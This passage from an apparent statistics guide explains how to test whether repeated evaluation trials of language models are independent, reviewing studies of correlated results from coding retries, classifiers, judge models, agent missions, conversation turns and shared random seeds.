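Formulas that hold for long sequences can give the wrong false alarm rate for short ones. Ritzwoller and Romano simulated sequences of 100 independent fair coin tosses and tested them for streakiness at a nominal false alarm rate of 5%. The test raised a false alarm 3.9% of the time when it compared outcomes after single heads and single tails, 2.0% when it used streaks of three, and 1.0% when it used streaks of four.

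The bias in the comparison makes streaky sequences look less streaky, so these tests reject too rarely and lose power. The same bias makes a test for alternation reject too often. A normal approximation with that bias suggests a false alarm rate of about 11% for a test that looks at results after streaks of three.

Errors are larger when failures are rare. Suppose a log of 300 trials has seven failures, two of them adjacent. The estimated correlation between neighbouring trials is 0.12. The Ljung–Box statistic with one lag is 4.5, which exceeds the threshold of 3.84, so the tester rejects independence. But 13% of shuffles of the log contain at least one adjacent pair, so the true p-value is 0.13.

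Shuffling solves this problem too. Małecka did something similar for tests of bank risk, replacing the large-sample distributions with ones simulated for the actual number of observations. A short log still contains little information, but the test then has the false alarm rate that the tester intended.

### Many tests on one log

To keep several tests from adding up to many false alarms, Ritzwoller and Romano use a stepwise correction when the tests are independent, as they are for separate tasks with nothing in common. They sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the i-th of s p-values with

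1 − 0.95^(1/(s − i + 1)).

For ten tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.0051, the second smallest below 0.0057, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The tester checks them in that order, stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold, and rejects independence only for the tasks before it. The probability of one or more false alarms is then at most 5%.

Tests on the same log usually give related p-values, since a log with few streaks also tends to have a high correlation between neighbouring trials. To get one overall p-value, the tester can apply all ten tests to every shuffle of the log and record the smallest p-value each time. The overall p-value is the share of shuffles whose smallest p-value is at least as low as the original log's smallest, and it is valid however closely the tests are related.

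The correction reduces power. At a threshold of 0.0051, the 1.96 in the formula for the number of trials becomes 2.80, so n rises from (2.8/r)² to (3.64/r)². Detecting a correlation of 0.1 with 80% power then takes about 1,325 trials instead of 784. Choosing one test before seeing the log makes the correction unnecessary, but this only helps if the tester has a good idea of what form the dependence would take.

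## What measurements on language models show

Published estimates of the correlation between repeated results range from close to zero to above 0.9. They differ mostly because the studies held different things fixed, which may be the task, the true label, the conversation or the random seed.

### Repeated trials of one task

If a reset works as intended, fresh trials of a task are independent given that task. Zhou and colleagues' results on repeated programming problems fit this prediction, since Cochran's Q did not reject independence. With the detailed prompt, the average pass rates of the five requests all lay between 59.5% and 60.3%, and no single system had a p-value below 0.079. In the comparison of neighbouring trials, neighbours agreed 2.2 percentage points less often than other pairs, with a standard error of about 1.3 points (implied by the p-value), so they are unlikely to agree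 even half a point more often than other pairs.

These checks could not detect slow drift or a cached answer returned all five times. Zhou and colleagues point out that such a cache would push the correlation between two trials of a problem close to 1, and only one system, Qwen-Turbo, came near that (0.95). A cache that answered every repeat is therefore unlikely for the other systems. Their lower correlations don't rule out a cache that answered some repeats, because a model that consistently generates the same solution also gives five equal results.

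Khalaf, Vithana and colleagues (2026), in *Circuits of LLM Classifiers*, measured dependence between eight classifiers, which are language models instructed to sort texts into two classes. They had each classifier judge each of 20 prompts from a safety dataset 100 times. For each pair of classifiers, they correlated the two sets of answers across the 100 calls for each prompt, then averaged over prompts. These averages ranged from −0.10 to 0.15. When they pooled the calls for all 20 prompts, the correlations reached 0.69.

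Differences between prompts can explain the jump. Suppose two classifiers each flag the same half of the prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and their answers to any given prompt are independent. Across all prompts, their answers have a correlation of 0.16/0.25 = 0.64, because both classifiers tend to flag the same prompts.

Khalaf and colleagues also tested all eight classifiers together. Their statistic is the sum of the eight classifiers' separate entropies minus the joint entropy of their answers, where entropy measures how unpredictable the answers are. It is zero only if the answers are independent. They compared the statistic with the values it took after they shuffled each classifier's answers separately. They rejected independence at the 5% level for one of the 20 prompts, which is the number expected by chance if the answers are independent.

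The joint test is not very sensitive, because eight yes/no answers can form 256 patterns and 100 calls are too few to estimate how often each occurs. It also checks only for dependence between classifiers. It pairs the first call to one classifier with the first call to another, and so on, so it can detect a disturbance that affects several classifiers at once if the paired calls happened at about the same time. A runs test on each classifier's 100 answers could check whether each answer depended on the one before it.

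In both studies, the same data look independent when the task is held fixed and strongly dependent when it is not. Zhou and colleagues calculated the interval produced by treating all 495 trials of a system as one i.i.d. sample. This interval was typically too narrow by a factor of 2.05 for claims about new problems, and too wide by a factor of 1.96 for claims about the 99 problems in the benchmark.

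### Ten judgments of one response

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, seem to find the opposite. They had seven open-weight models judge whether responses to reasoning questions agreed with a reference answer. Human annotators had already labelled each response as correct or incorrect. Each model judged 250 responses ten times under each of three prompts, for a total of 52,500 judgments. On the part of the benchmark with equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses, the correlation between two judgments of the same response ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. Ten judgments therefore contained as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

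The calculation holds the true label fixed, but not the response. Among incorrect responses, for example, it compares the variance in the share of acceptances across responses with p(1 − p)/10, the variance expected if the judge accepted every incorrect response with the same probability p. The observed variance is far larger because some wrong answers are much more convincing than others. The correlation measures these differences between responses, and would be just as high if every judgment came from a fresh session. Zhang and Martinez model the ten judgments as independent given the response's own acceptance rate. Their analysis could not reveal a violation of this assumption, because it uses only the number of acceptances per response, not their order.

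Ten fresh judgments of one incorrect response therefore count as ten independent judgments when estimating how often this judge accepts that response, but as only one or two when estimating how often it accepts incorrect responses in general. Further repeats add almost nothing to the second estimate. Even for the model whose judgments of a response varied most under the standard prompt, going from ten judgments to twenty would raise the effective number only from 1.81 to 1.89.

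Ignoring this kind of dependence can bias an estimate as well as make its error bar too narrow. Zhang and Martinez tried to estimate the judges' error rates without the human labels, using a standard method that infers the true labels from the pattern of judgments and assumes that judgments are independent given the true label. Suppose a judge always accepts a fifth of the incorrect responses and always rejects the other incorrect ones. If its judgments were independent, an incorrect response would be accepted ten times out of ten with a probability of 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. The method would therefore classify a response with ten acceptances as correct and estimate that the judge hardly ever errs.

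With the real judges, the method also underestimated the sum of the two error rates (accepting incorrect responses and rejecting correct ones) in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark part, typically by 31 percentage points. Its 95% intervals for the rate of wrong acceptances never contained the value computed from the human labels. After Zhang and Martinez replaced the binomial distribution with a beta-binomial, the intervals contained that value in 19 of 21 cases on the balanced part of the benchmark and 12 of 21 on the harder part.

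### A new task for every trial

Task difficulty produces no serial dependence if every trial draws a new task at random, just as picking a new coin at random before every toss gives an i.i.d. sequence. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) provides a large example. In its main experiment, two agents worked one after the other on simulated retail and finance tasks, called missions. Fixed code, not a language model, graded each agent. The three campaigns of 6,000 missions used different models for the second agent.

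Bhardwaj and colleagues then tested whether an agent's results depended on its earlier results. They computed the autocorrelations at distances of one to ten missions, and the resulting design effect, for 19 combinations of agent and condition, some of them from smaller side experiments. The largest correlation between consecutive missions was 0.055. The largest design effect was 1.15, and many were below 1.

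These figures are close to what we would expect if the trials were independent. With 6,000 independent trials, a design effect estimated from ten distances has a standard deviation of about 0.08, so the largest of 19 such estimates should be around 1.15. Smaller experiments produce noisier estimates.

The test would miss small changes that last a long time. Suppose a server alternates between failure rates of 35% and 41%, switching on average once in 1,000 missions. The first ten autocorrelations are all below 0.004 and give a design effect of 1.08, which is within the noise. But the correlation continues over hundreds of missions, so the true design effect for a campaign of 6,000 missions is about 4.5.

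The published counts allow a further check, because the first agent was the same in all three campaigns. It failed on 2,366, 2,355 and 2,276 missions. The dispersion statistic for these counts is 3.4 on 2 degrees of freedom (p = 0.18), so the campaigns differed no more than independent trials might. Three counts are weak evidence, though, because the statistic would be this low about three times in ten even with the slowly switching server. All the experiments also took place within about four hours on a single day, so neither test could detect a condition that lasted all day.

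Some of the strongest dependence in these measurements comes from the same study. When both agents used the same model, their failures on a mission had a correlation of 0.92. They failed on 39% and 37% of missions, so if their failures were independent, both would have failed on about 15%, but both failed on 36%. The first agent handing a bad result to the second may explain some of this correlation, but it cannot explain all of it, because Bhardwaj and colleagues also found a strong association in side experiments where the agents never saw each other's output. Both agents on a mission face the same difficulty, which consecutive missions don't share. Each mission ran only once, so the data can't show whether the agents' failures would still be correlated across repeated runs of the same mission.

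### Turns of one conversation

Each reply in a conversation depends on everything before it, so the turns are not independent trials. In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, Schessl (2026) measured what happens when researchers analyse them as if they were. The data are 202 conversations between four people and several chatbots, with 11,639 turns (a user's message plus the reply). One person supplied 79% of the turns. A language model labelled each reply as manipulative or not and assigned two further labels. Schessl then computed 66 measures of each turn, such as how far its meaning had moved from the previous one.

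The median correlation between the labels of consecutive turns was 0.35 for manipulation and 0.31 and 0.16 for the other two labels. For the measures, the correlation ranged from −0.39 to 0.92, depending largely on how each was constructed. A running total changes little between turns, so it is highly correlated with its previous value, whereas a measure of change can alternate between high and low values, which produces a negative correlation.

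Some conversations also had higher rates of manipulative replies than others, and differences between conversations accounted for 40% of the variation in the manipulation label. A correlation of 0.35 between neighbouring turns would alone produce a share of only about 3.5%. If every conversation had the average length of 58 turns, a 40% share would give a design effect of about 23 for the overall rate of manipulative replies, so the 11,639 turns would provide about as much information about that rate as 500 independent ones.

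Schessl tested 113 associations between a measure and a label. When Schessl treated turns as independent, 65 were significant after a correction for multiple testing. All 65 remained significant after a correction for the correlation between neighbouring turns, but 46% failed when Schessl resampled whole conversations, which also allows for differences in level between conversations, leaving 35. One running total had a correlation of 0.186 with the manipulation label over all turns, but only 0.024 within conversations. This suggests that conditions shared by a whole conversation mattered more than the influence of one turn on the next, although resampling captures both and can't separate them.

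Some of the dependence may come from the grading. The judge's input included a summary of the whole conversation and its own five preceding rows of labels, so it could have repeated an earlier verdict even where the chatbot's behaviour had changed. The size of the problem also varies between datasets: on three public collections of conversations with human labels, the same comparison overturned 0%, 0% and 5.3% of the significant findings. These figures apply to evaluators who score many turns of a session and count each as a trial, not to those who reset the system before every trial. The hidden-state models described earlier address the same situation of many scored turns in one session.

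### One random seed for a whole round

Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, had small open models answer whole benchmarks many times. In most campaigns, every answer had its own random seed. In one campaign, Qwen2.5-7B answered 500 multiple-choice questions in each of 100 rounds, and all questions in a round shared a seed, which changed between rounds. Sharing a seed this way is an easy mistake to make in evaluation software.

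A shared seed links the answers to different questions because of how the software picks each token. It draws a random number for every possible token, divides the token's probability by that number, and picks the token with the highest result. Suppose the numbers are 0.9 for "B" and 0.2 for "C". If the model gives B a probability of 60% and C 40% on one question, the results are 0.67 and 2.0, so the answer is C. If the probabilities on another question are 80% and 20%, the results are 0.89 and 1.0, and the answer is again C. Over many seeds, the model still chooses B 60% of the time on the first question and 80% on the second. But within a round, the same random numbers push all the answers towards the same letter.

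A natural check is to count the correct answers in each round and compare the variance of the counts with what independence predicts. Ali did this for the borderline questions, which the model answered correctly in 5% to 95% of the rounds. The variance was 0.83 times the predicted value with the shared seed, and 0.61 to 1.09 times the predicted value in the 12 campaigns with separate seeds. Because the shared-seed result fell within the range for separate seeds, this check did not reveal a problem.

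The count misses the dependence because a round that favours C gains on questions whose correct answer is C and loses on the others. An invented example shows how completely this can cancel. Take 40 borderline questions, ten for each correct letter, and let each round favour one letter at random. The model answers a question correctly with probability 80% if the round favours its correct letter and 40% otherwise, which makes 50% on average. Whichever letter the round favours, the expected number of correct answers is

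10 × 0.8 + 30 × 0.4 = 20.

Two questions with the same correct letter have a correlation of 0.12, and two with different letters have a correlation of −0.04. Each question has nine partners of the first kind and 30 of the second, so the design effect for the total is

1 + 9 × 0.12 − 30 × 0.04 = 0.88.

The positive and negative correlations almost cancel, so the design effect is close to 1 even though nearly every pair of trials is dependent. In the blocks of three described earlier, the design effect was 1 because every pair was independent.

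The tester can reveal the dependence by subtracting the number of correct answers on B questions from the number on A questions. The negative correlations then add to the variance instead of reducing it. The variance is 1 + 9 × 0.12 + 10 × 0.04 = 2.48 times what it would be if the results were independent.

Ali's test in effect covers every such sum. It computes the largest eigenvalue of the table of correlations between all pairs of borderline questions. When each question's results are scaled to the same variance, this eigenvalue is the largest factor by which dependence multiplies the variance of any weighted sum of the results. With equal weights, the factor is roughly the design effect of the count. In the example, the largest eigenvalue is 2.48.

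Because the test picks the best weights after seeing the data, it finds a factor above 1 even in pure noise. For large tables of independent results, the largest eigenvalue comes out near

(1 + √(questions/rounds))².

With 41 borderline questions and 100 rounds, this limit is 2.69. The shared-seed campaign had a largest eigenvalue of 10.00, and three more eigenvalues exceeded the limit. The correct letter explained 73% of the variation in the test's weights, although the test used only whether answers were right or wrong. In all 12 campaigns with separate seeds, the largest eigenvalue stayed below the limit.

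Whether the shared seed makes an error bar unreliable depends on the claim the error bar supports. The random numbers were new in each round, so the 100 answers to any one question were still i.i.d., and a runs test on them would correctly find no dependence. The usual error bar for the total score was also adequate, because the correlations between questions cancelled out. But the error bar for a comparison between groups of questions can be badly wrong if the groups differ in their correct answer letters.

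The cancellation also depends on the correct answers being spread evenly across the letters. If A were the correct answer to all 40 questions in the example, the design effect would be 1 + 39 × 0.12 = 5.7. A set of attack prompts may be closer to this case than a multiple-choice test is. If most refusals begin with the same word, random numbers that make that word more likely also make every attack in the round less likely to succeed. Ali did not test this, but the mechanism would be the same.

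### Shared example questions

In two further campaigns, Ali gave each answer its own seed but put the same five solved example questions in every prompt within a round, drawing new examples for each round. The largest eigenvalue again exceeded the limit. It was 11.31 against a limit of 6.89 for Llama-3-8B, and 4.77 against 3.86 for Qwen2.5-7B.

Llama-3-8B tended to copy the answer letters of the examples, so a round with many Bs among its examples produced more Bs among its answers. This time the dependence did not cancel in the count, whose variance was 1.51 times the predicted value (p = 0.001). This excess corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.002 between any two of the 264 borderline questions. Qwen2.5-7B did not copy the letters, but two of its rounds agreed more often on the borderline questions when they had an example in common (p = 0.0005).

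An evaluator who used one set of examples throughout a campaign would see neither effect, because the choice of examples would be a constant common cause of all the results.

### What the eigenvalue test can miss

Ali measured the test's power by adding artificial dependence to simulated data. The test always detected a shared influence that gave all 173 of one model's borderline questions a correlation of about 0.025. With only 43 borderline questions, it detected the same influence in 47% of simulations. Checking the variance of the number of correct answers works better in that case, because a correlation of 0.025 among 43 questions doubles the variance, and 100 rounds are enough to detect a doubling almost every time. The two checks therefore complement each other, and the campaigns with separate seeds passed both.

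Dependence within a small group of questions is harder to find. When only nine questions shared an influence, the eigenvalue test detected it in at most a quarter of simulations, even with correlations of about 0.1. The test also can't detect a condition that stays the same in every round, because it takes each question's success rate as given. Ali ran models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters using software that gave each answer its own random number generator. The results confirm that separate seeds work as intended in this setup, but they don't cover the caches, routing and overloads of a commercial service.

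Ali also applied the method to a table with a row for each of 24 models instead of each round, using one answer per question from each model. Results on different questions were correlated mainly because strong models got more questions right. The next strongest pattern again depended on which letter was the correct answer. Much of it came from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time. A researcher could easily have mistaken this pattern for a gap in knowledge that several models shared.

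### Which results apply to repeated trials of one task

The correlations differ so much because the pairs of results behind them have different things in common.

| Pair of results | Correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Two trials of a coding problem, given the problem | none detected | Zhou and colleagues |
| The same trials, pooled over problems | 0.59 to 0.95 | Zhou and colleagues |
| Two classifiers' answers, given the prompt | −0.10 to 0.15 | Khalaf and colleagues |
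| The same answers, pooled over prompts | up to 0.69 | Khalaf and colleagues |
| Two judgments of a response, given its true label | 0.50 to 0.93 | Zhang and Martinez |
| Two consecutive missions, each with a new task | at most 0.055 | Bhardwaj and colleagues |
| Two agents with the same model on one mission | 0.92 | Bhardwaj and colleagues |
| Labels of two consecutive turns in a conversation | 0.16 to 0.35 (medians) | Schessl |

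The first row is the most relevant to an evaluator who repeats one attack 100 times in fresh sessions. The high correlations in the pooled data come largely from differences between tasks, which a campaign with only one task doesn't have. The third row and Ali's campaigns with separate seeds give indirect support, since they test whether results from different classifiers or different questions are correlated. The high correlations are relevant to an evaluator who pools many tasks, grades the same response repeatedly or counts each turn of a conversation as a separate result. That evaluator should treat the task, the response or the conversation, respectively, as the independent unit.

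The evidence on repeating a single attack is weaker than one would expect from the number of trials. Zhou and colleagues ran only five trials per problem and prompt, all in one batch job, so the trials may have shared the provider's conditions that day. If a common cause gave 100 trials of one task a correlation of just 0.01, the variance of the failure rate would roughly double. None of these studies could have detected such a correlation, because that takes many separate campaigns on different days.
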